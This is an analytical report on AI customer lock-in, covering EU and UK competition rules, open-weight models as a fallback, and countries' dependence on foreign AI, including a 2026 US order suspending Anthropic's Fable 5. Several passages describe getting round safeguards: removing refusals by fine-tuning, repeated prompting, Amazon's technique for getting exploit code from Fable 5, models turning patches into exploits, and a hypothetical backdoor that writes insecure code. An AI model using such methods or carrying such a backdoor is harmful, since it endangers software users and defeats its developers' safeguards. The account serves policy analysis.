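The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to leave. A provider can require at most two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can extend the transition once. Providers can charge no more than their costs for switching, including for taking data out, until 12 January 2027, and nothing from that date.

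The Act covers "data processing services", which include rented computing power and software delivered over the internet. An AI model that customers reach through an API probably fits, although legislators wrote the definition with ordinary cloud services in mind. If so, the furniture shop can take its instructions, its customers' messages and the agent's answers. It probably cannot take a fine-tuned model, because the Act excludes data that would reveal the provider's trade secrets or that intellectual property law protects. The strongest duty, to help customers get equivalent results after a move, applies only to providers of basic infrastructure such as storage and computing power.

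Free data transfer will do little for the shop. At Amazon's long-standing list price of about 9 cents a gigabyte, moving 10 gigabytes of case notes would cost less than a dollar. A laboratory moving 100 terabytes of training data would save around $8,000, a small amount compared with the cost of training. In 2024, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had already stopped charging transfer fees to customers who left completely. A customer who uses two clouds at once may still have to pay the cost of moving data between them after January 2027, and a customer who breaks a long contract may still owe a penalty.

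In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the Data Act. The proposal would exempt smaller providers and providers of customised services from most of the switching rules for contracts signed before the Act began to apply, but would keep the ban on switching charges.

A second law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), puts extra duties on *gatekeepers*, large platforms that businesses rely on to reach customers. In June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft of its preliminary view that their clouds should be designated gatekeepers, though it acknowledged that neither meets the law's numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, cited a Bloomberg report that the decision was in draft. The decision was still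 pending in early December, when Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, cited Reuters as saying that the Commission would go ahead. Designation would make it easier to leave the data centres that run an AI model, but would not by itself require a laboratory to make its model easier to leave.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched each year. The inquiry group blamed transfer fees, technical differences and Microsoft's software licences, which made its programs more expensive to run on rival clouds. The group recommended that the CMA consider, early in 2026, giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the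 CMA write rules for each of them. It imposed no remedies itself. As with the European cases, the investigation is relevant to AI mainly because models run in the companies' data centres.

### Rival assistants on phones and in WhatsApp

The EU's rules for phones apply directly to AI assistants. Someone with an Android phone can already install ChatGPT instead of Google's Gemini, but Google reserves many of the phone's functions for its own assistant. Gemini can wake at a spoken phrase and carry out tasks inside other apps, while a rival that the user installs mostly cannot. Switching is easy, but these restrictions make the alternative worse than it needs to be.

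On 16 July 2026 the European Commission used the DMA to specify how Google must open Android features to rivals. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes 11 features that Google must make available free of charge on every manufacturer's Android phones, including voice activation, access to what is on the screen, the ability to act in other apps, and fair use of the phone's processor. Google must also share any new function of these features as soon as its own assistant gets it. Most of the changes are due by August 2027. The last one, which lets several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time, is due by August 2028.

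About 60 per cent of European mobile users have Android phones, so this could give them much better alternatives. A second decision on the same day requires Google to share anonymised search data from January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) confirms that chatbots with a search function can apply for this data.

An assistant that can read the screen and press buttons in any app is dangerous if somebody hijacks it, since it might open a banking app. The Commission therefore allows Google to require certification before a rival can use five of the most sensitive features. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, objects that these five are also the most valuable to a competitor. Google would approve the outside bodies that certify rivals, and could withdraw a certificate or suspend a rival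 that it believed was about to harm users. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper must not choose who benefits from interoperability.

The security risk is real, and the rules limit Google's discretion by requiring objective criteria and a decision within four weeks. But some criteria are vague, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened" against attack, and a rival could lose months arguing over what that means. Certification by a body that Google neither chose nor controlled would protect users just as well.

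Meta had opened an interface that let people talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity and other assistants through WhatsApp, which it owns. In January 2026 it closed the interface to all general-purpose assistants except its own. In March it let rivals back in for a fee, which the EU's competition chief described as too high for competitors to sustain (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

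On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Italy's competition authority had already taken interim measures (Wolters Kluwer, *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*). The Commission acted quickly because a company could win a fast-growing market long before an ordinary investigation finished, according to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

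Meta complained that the order gives OpenAI and "some of the largest companies in the world" free use of a product that other businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This is a fair objection to a price of zero, but it doesn't justify shutting rivals out, and the Commission might eventually accept a moderate fee. Meta's better argument is probably that rivals don't need WhatsApp because they have their own apps. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August. The law firm Steptoe notes that the court suspended a similar emergency order against the data company IMS Health in 2001.

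The Commission had to rely on general competition law because no duty in the DMA applied. The DMA's messaging rules require WhatsApp to connect with other messaging services, but not with AI assistants. Steptoe points out that regulators can more easily challenge a company that withdraws access than one that never gave it. This could encourage a dominant laboratory to keep its interfaces closed from the start.

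### Whether older rules led people to switch

Phone numbers provide the most encouraging evidence. Before number portability, changing phone company meant telling everyone a new number. American mobile customers gained the right to keep their numbers in November 2003. Minjung Park (2011), in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, found that over the next seven months prices fell by about 1 per cent on plans with the fewest minutes, 5 per cent on medium plans and 7 per cent on the largest. The companies lowered prices for everyone on a plan, so even customers who never switched benefited from the right to take their numbers elsewhere.

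The speed of transfers also mattered. Sean Lyons (2006), in *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability*, compared countries and found that portability increased switching and lowered prices where a transfer took no more than about five days, but had no clear effect where it took longer. Easier switching did not always help small companies. In Hong Kong, Shi, Chiang and Rhee (2006) found that it could move customers towards the larger networks, which offered cheap calls among their own subscribers.

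Making it easier to switch has worked less well in banking. In September 2013 British banks introduced a free service that moves a customer's current account within seven working days, transfers regular payments and redirects any that go to the old account. About 1.2 million accounts moved in the first year, 22 per cent more than in the year before. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority found that only about 3 per cent of personal customers changed bank in a year, even though many could have saved money. The service had removed most of the work of switching, but many customers still saw little difference between banks or never thought about leaving.

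There is little sign that the GDPR's right to data portability has made people switch services. *Data Portability between Online Services* (Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues, 2021) examined 182 websites and apps more than two years after the right took effect. Few offered a way to import data from a competitor, so users who obtained a file often had nowhere to put it. The most popular services exported more data than smaller ones did. *The Right to Data Portability in Practice* (Wong and Henderson, 2019) describes 230 requests to different organisations, which returned files in many different formats, some of which did not meet the legal standard. Neither study measured switching, but a right that produces unusable files is unlikely to have increased it much.

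Number portability worked because the number was most of what a subscriber would lose by switching, and calls work in much the same way on any network. The furniture shop would lose its knowledge of how provider A's model behaves, which is harder to transfer. Even with shared standards and a router, the shop would still spend 27 of its 41 days on new instructions and tests. No export rule can shorten that work, but a regulator can make provider A keep the old agent running while the shop does it. The Data Act already requires this during the transition period, if it applies to AI models at all.

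## Open-weight models as a fallback

The furniture shop could also keep a model of its own. Once the shop has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot take it back, raise its price or change how it behaves. The developer could go bankrupt or stop serving Ireland, and the copy would answer customers exactly as before. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes such a model as a base that providers "can't change or deprecate", meaning retire. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models.)

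Unlike moving to a rival laboratory, downloading an open-weight model frees a customer from depending on any laboratory. The copy protects the customer even if all the laboratories raise their prices together or only one remains. Suppose the dominant system is worth 100 a month to a firm and every rival has closed. The firm's best alternative is a downloaded model worth 60 a month after paying for the chips, and moving would cost 10 a month. The provider can then charge up to 50 a month (100 − 60 + 10) before the firm leaves. Without the downloaded model, it could charge up to 100.

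### What a copy still needs

A downloaded model does nothing until somebody runs it, and its user still needs several things from other people.

| What the user needs | Who could withhold it | How soon the user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Cloud companies, chipmakers, governments that control exports | At once if the chips are rented, after some years if the user owns them |
| Electricity | The local grid | At once |
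| Skilled staff | Other employers who pay more | At the next fault or security problem |
| A lawful licence | The developer, for later versions, and the user's own government | When the terms or the law change |
| New versions | The developer and its government | Within months for some work, perhaps never for other work |

Open-weight licences differ in what they allow. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published its GLM-5.3 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter or sell it. Epoch AI lists other models, such as Google's Gemma 4, as open only for restricted use. If a developer tightens its terms, the new terms normally apply only to people who download later versions, so an old copy under a generous licence remains useful as a fallback.

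Chips are the largest expense. The memory that a model's parameters take up is

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up 500 gigabytes. Many *accelerators*, the chips that run AI models, have 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone need seven of them. Servers usually hold eight, which together have 640 gigabytes. The remaining 140 gigabytes can serve as working memory, which stores data about the conversations in progress. If a long conversation takes 5 gigabytes, the server can handle 28 at once.

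The same calculation works for models published in 2026. The parameter counts come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the investor Tunguz (2026) and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Fewest 80-gigabyte accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 320 billion | 160 GB | 2, with no room for working memory |
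| Inkling | Thinking Machines (US) | 975 billion | 488 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Storing parameters at 4 bits slightly reduces accuracy. The trillion-parameter model would need 25 accelerators at 16 bits. Five newer chips with 288 gigabytes each would be enough to hold Kimi K3 at 4 bits.

If accelerators rent for $3 an hour each, eight of them cost about $210,000 a year. A server with eight accelerators draws around 10 kilowatts, so at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour its electricity costs only about $9,000 a year. The furniture shop would be foolish to spend $210,000 a year on a server. It could instead buy access from one of the many companies that run open-weight models, and if that company treated it badly, it could switch to another that runs the same model. A large bank might consider its own server worth the price as insurance, although one server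 could handle only part of its work.

Small models need much less memory than large ones. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 takes 15.5 gigabytes when its weights are stored at 4 bits each, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year.

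### How far behind they are

Testers express the gap in months by finding when a closed model first scored at least as high as an open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

| Tester and date | Model | What the test covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of leading models | General ability | 3 |
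| US government, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subject areas | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January | General ability | 4 |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The American estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, based on which models solve which tasks. On its scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If an open-weight model solves half of a set of tasks, a closed model 200 points ahead would solve about three-quarters.

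UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated company networks. On the short tasks, it did about as well as models released four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks. In 2025 it had measured lags of six to ten months, so the gap in hacking had narrowed.

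It also warned that open-weight models might not match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3, and *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found it to be the best open-weight model at hacking. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), a joint British and American test, found Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models.

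Open-weight models can trail closed models by only a few months and still be much worse. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A customer switching from it to GLM-5.2 would get a model that scores nine points lower. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) argues that closed models tend to cope better with unfamiliar work than open-weight models with similar scores, so the practical loss may be larger than the nine points suggest.

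Low prices make up for some of this. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of equal measured ability in 2025, yet accounted for less than 30 per cent of usage on OpenRouter. The price gap has since narrowed for the best open models. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $6.12 a task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. The gap was wider for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a weaker model, which cost $0.28 a task against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at a price 40 per cent below Anthropic's for Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

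Businesses now use open-weight models for serious work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich, but that nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025. The American Action Forum reports that developers have made more than 113,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Nobody knows how many people use open-weight models, because copies on private computers don't send out usage data.

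### How long a copy stays useful

A copy does not get worse with age, but the work it has to do may get harder. The company that sorts invoices could use the same model for many years, replacing only the chips. The bank that trades against other banks cannot. If a job can tolerate a model up to G points behind the frontier, the copy starts g points behind, and the frontier rises by r points a year, then the copy is good enough for

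(G − g) / r years

Epoch AI puts the average gap between open-weight models and the frontier at 8 points, and the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year. If the bank can tolerate a gap of 15 points, its copy of an open-weight model stays within that limit for (15 − 8)/14 years, or six months. If automated research tripled the pace of progress, that would fall to two months. To stay protected for longer, the bank needs somebody to keep publishing better open-weight models.

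Users can improve their copy of a model to some extent. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its description of *GLM-5.3* attributes every gain to *post-training*, the further training a model receives after learning from a vast collection of text. Z.ai reports a 50 per cent improvement on its own coding test. Another organisation with enough chips and skilled researchers could do similar work on downloaded weights even if Z.ai never published another model, but the furniture shop could not.

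### Reliance on Chinese models

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and some American politicians see them as a new dependence. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation that examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. It found that American businesses were adopting Chinese models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026).

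Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs the models on infrastructure in the United States, and neither it nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, could not switch off Airbnb's assistant, so Airbnb is better protected against a cut-off than most customers of American laboratories.

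The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to replace. The comparison is weak on the risk of being cut off, because a downloaded model doesn't need spare parts and updates from its maker the way a network does. It is stronger on the risk of hidden faults. A developer could train a model to write slightly insecure code in certain circumstances, and the fault would remain in every copy. Companies also modify and rename these models, so a buyer may not know that a product contains one. The committees say that replacing such a model can take months.

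*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a report with 12 recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The report also calls for a list of the AI components in each product and for an American open-weight programme. Permission to switch is one condition for exit, and the bans would remove it. A federal contractor whose American provider doubled its prices could no longer fall back on a Chinese model such as Qwen, and the provider would know that. The bans would weaken the exit option much less if a good American open-weight model were available before they took effect.

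### The dispute over distillation

Chinese open-weight models may owe some of their quality to closed models. The House committees accuse major Chinese developers of distilling American models, using fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

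Distillation itself is not in dispute, since developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The House committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. American laboratories have a commercial interest in that view because it implies that their cheapest competitors stole from them.

If the laboratories manage to stop distillation, its importance will become clearer. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that in October 2026 Anthropic began preventing users from editing conversation histories, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. If the committees are right and such measures work, Chinese open-weight models should fall further behind. They would also be a poor fallback in the case that matters most, because followers could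 not distill a model that a dominant laboratory kept for internal use.

### American and European alternatives

American developers do publish weights, including OpenAI, which released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Thinking Machines, which released Inkling in July 2026. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) also names Meta and the start-up Reflection AI as American open-weight developers. But the House committees found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete at the price and performance customers wanted. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, almost 11 points below Kimi K2.6, though the latter came out eight months later.

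In August, Microsoft (2026) published a letter calling for a strong American open-weight ecosystem, arguing that it would give people more control over the technology they rely on. Congress is considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Microsoft would gain from such a policy because it rents out the chips that open-weight models run on.

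Europe's main publisher of open-weight models is the French company Mistral. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, under a licence that allows commercial use. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up about 338 gigabytes, which fits on a single eight-chip server. A European hospital could therefore run the model without a contract with an American or Chinese laboratory, though the chips would still be American designs.

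### If the publishers stop

Only a few companies publish the weights of models near the frontier, and they can stop at any time. Some have already become more selective. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Meta had published the weights of its earlier Llama models. The House committees say that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

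An AI company that is behind its competitors has good reasons to publish its model weights. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes how cheap, open models attract users whose work improves the models, which attracts more users. Once the company catches up, it could stop publishing weights and charge for access. Open weights may therefore be least reliably available for the most capable models, which customers of a dominant laboratory would most want as a fallback.

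The Chinese companies that release open-weight models could run out of money. Stanford HAI considers the long-term viability of their business models uncertain, and Interconnects expected them to have trouble raising funds as early as late 2026, which would affect their models three to nine months later. The House committees say the Chinese state already helps the companies with investment and cheap compute. It could also cover their losses, but it would then have more influence over what they publish.

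The Chinese government could also forbid the publication of model weights. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and AI that is secure and controllable. Graham Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Analysts told Shen that the rules might soon change (*China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, 2026). The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

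Airbnb's assistant would keep working if all of this happened. The bank would have about six months to find something else.

### The case against publishing weights

Nobody can take an open-weight model away from its users, which makes it a strong exit option but also means that criminals can keep using it. When a company finds that someone is using its closed model to hack hospitals, it can ban the account, add a filter or withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that publishing a model's weights permanently removes all of these options. If each of 20 releases had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing severe harm, the chance that at least one would do so is about 18 per cent.

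The safeguards inside the model do not help much. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, and the House committees put the cost at a few thousand dollars. UK AISI did not need to do this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after a few repeated attempts. The think tank CNAS (2026) says one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams in CAISI's tests, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

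These models can now do real damage. Software developers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the hole. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, given published fixes for the Firefox browser, built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. To be attacked, a victim only had to visit a web page. According to the House committees, an American laboratory reported in September that the latest Z.ai model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier.

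The committees also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Critics predicted this kind of harm, but the attacker might also have succeeded with a closed model.

Open-weight models undergo little checking before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of their proposed standards, while most met none. MacCarthy reports that the American government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models.

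Engineered viruses may be a greater danger than hacking. A software company can repair a flaw within days, but nobody can protect people from a new virus that quickly. If a future model could guide an amateur through making one, the case against publishing its weights would be overwhelming, however useful the model was as a fallback.

### Marginal risk, defence and delay

Defenders of open weights reply that the risk of publishing a model should be measured by how much it adds to what criminals can already do with ordinary hacking tools and with closed models used under false names. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level to Mythos Preview, and more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert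 saw little public sign of disaster.

A wave of serious security flaws followed in October 2026, including cases involving PHP2Shell and GitLab, a platform for storing code. Lambert largely stands by the argument but is now "nervous about it", and concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. Lambert also points out that an attacker with a working attack on Firefox still has to get people to visit the web page.

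The marginal argument does not account for how risk accumulates across releases, and more evidence of this kind will not fix that. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, ten in a row might still add a great deal of risk. The few months by which open-weight models trail closed ones are also the time defenders have to prepare.

Defenders can use open-weight models too, including those whom the laboratories would turn away. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help fend off an attack on its systems, and Cisco has published models that look for flaws in code. But in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety researcher Papadatos says the argument that open-weight models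 help defenders is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week while a hospital needs much longer to change its defences. That seems right for hospitals but not for companies like Hugging Face, which have the engineers to respond quickly.

Developers can also publish in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Vetted security companies evaluated the model during that time. Two weeks is enough to repair a few known flaws but not to update every hospital's computers. A developer might prefer to remove the hacking ability altogether and publish the rest, but Z.ai's experience suggests that this would be difficult, because hacking ability grew faster than expected as it scaled up post-training.

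A longer delay would be safer, but it would affect some customers more than others. If developers held back each model for six months while defenders prepared, the bank's copy would start about 15 points behind the frontier instead of 8 and would already be out of date when it arrived. The company that sorts invoices would wait six months once and hardly notice the delay after that.

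## Countries that depend on foreign AI

A bank in a dispute with one American AI laboratory can switch to another, but a country in a dispute with the US government gains little by doing so, because every American laboratory has to obey that government. The country has to use Chinese models, models it has already downloaded, or whatever models it can build itself.

### How trade becomes power

*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (Hirschman, 1945) explains how Nazi Germany gained influence over its smaller neighbours through this kind of dependence. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for little more than 1 per cent of Germany's. Stopping the trade would have done great damage in Bulgaria and hardly any in Germany, so Germany could ask for favours without openly threatening to stop it.

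In Hirschman's account, the larger country's power grows with how much the smaller one gains from the trade, how long and painful replacing that trade would be, and how many people in the smaller country make their living from it. Those people become a lobby for the larger country. For example, firms that have built their products on an American model have good reason to press their own government to avoid disputes with the United States.

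A small country could protect itself by spreading its trade among many partners, and Hirschman's concentration index measured how far it had done so. A government that divides its AI spending equally among four American laboratories has four suppliers if the index counts laboratories, but only one if it counts the countries whose laws they obey.

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended this argument from trade between pairs of countries to networks. Money and data tend to pass through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the *chokepoint effect*, or watch what passes through, which they call the *panopticon effect*. They call the practice "weaponised interdependence", and their examples were the messaging system that banks use for international payments and the infrastructure of the internet.

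*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the theory to AI, where the hub is a few models and the clouds that serve them. The panopticon effect could matter as much as the chokepoint. A foreign ministry that drafts its papers with an American model sends them to an American company. Anthropic, for example, kept data from customers of its Claude Fable 5 model for 30 days so it could investigate misuse, but a government with authority over the company might want the data for other reasons.

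A dominant state can also combine threats across separate relationships, such as trade and AI supply, to extract concessions. Akimitsu cites economic research by Clayton and colleagues on how states coordinate threats in this way. A country that could easily resist pressure over tariffs might give in if the dominant state also threatened its hospitals' access to AI.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few organisations that would use it to defend software. Three days later, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The rule covered foreigners living in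 the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

The government did not publish the letter, and Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the government issued the order as a last resort.

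The partner was Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and reports that all of them could write equivalent code. If so, the order withheld only what a hacker could get elsewhere. There may have been another reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes one unnamed source as saying that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos.

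Before this order, the Commerce Department had used export controls on chips, and briefly on model weights, but never on access to a running model. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely was not an export, and a bill to change that was still before Congress. Mayer Brown reports that an American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

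On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access to the model for some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic had earlier given the previous version, Mythos Preview, to 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). At the end of June, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its foreign partners could have access to Mythos 5.

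The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. According to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and deal with security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but refuses more harmless programming requests than before. The company promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and some of its compute for their own tests. Foreign customers had no part in these negotiations, although the terms changed the product they were buying.

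### What users did without Fable 5

The best evidence on what customers did comes from programmers. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used public GitHub records to track the software changes proposed by 297 people who had used Fable 5 during its three days on sale. In those three days, 82 per cent of their proposals listed Fable 5 as the model that had helped. During the suspension, 75 per cent listed Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a standard programming test.

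Programmers who had used Fable 5 did not produce less during the suspension. They each opened 5.0 proposals a day, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out. Hua compared them with 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5, and estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposals accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3, so the true effect could be zero. Acceptance is also a weak test of quality, because in a sample of these proposals the programmers had approved 95 per cent of the accepted ones themselves. In the two weeks after Fable 5 returned, only 27 per cent of proposals named it, perhaps because it now refused more requests and soon cost extra.

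OpenRouter's traffic provides some evidence of customers leaving Anthropic altogether. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, found that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of the order to 17.6 per cent in the last week of June, while the Chinese developer Z.ai's share rose from almost nothing to 6.7 per cent. Z.ai would have gained customers even without the order, because it released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, but the post treats the shift as business that Washington handed to China. Total traffic on OpenRouter also grew by a third between the week before Fable 5 came out and the end of June, so the post's figures imply that Anthropic was handling more work there by the end of that period.

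Neither set of records separates Americans from foreigners. The order took the models away from both, so the records could not show how a country copes when it loses a model that its competitors keep.

### What a cut-off of 19 days can show

The order showed that the United States could withdraw a commercial AI model from the whole world in an evening. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers who bought access to Fable 5 through the big cloud platforms lost it at the same time as everyone else, because the model's developer had to comply. Alliances gave no protection, since the first letter exempted no country. Most customers had no right to compensation.

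Customers coped because they still had Opus 4.8, but a second letter could have covered that model too. Their experience that month is therefore weak evidence of how they would cope with losing all American models.

It is also weak evidence about the effects of a long cut-off. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone had built anything important on it. The frontier advances less than a point on Epoch AI's index in 19 days, so a country that kept its existing models but received no newer ones would hardly notice in that time. After a year, it would be about 14 points behind.

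The order arose from a dispute with Anthropic, and allies lost access as a side effect. The United States did not use it to extract anything from a foreign government, so the case is good evidence that it can cut off allies' access but weak evidence that it intends to coerce them. Commercial interests seem to have restrained the government somewhat. Rozenshtein observed at the time that it wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Those interests would be less of a restraint on a government that cared more about a dispute than about its AI labs' foreign sales.

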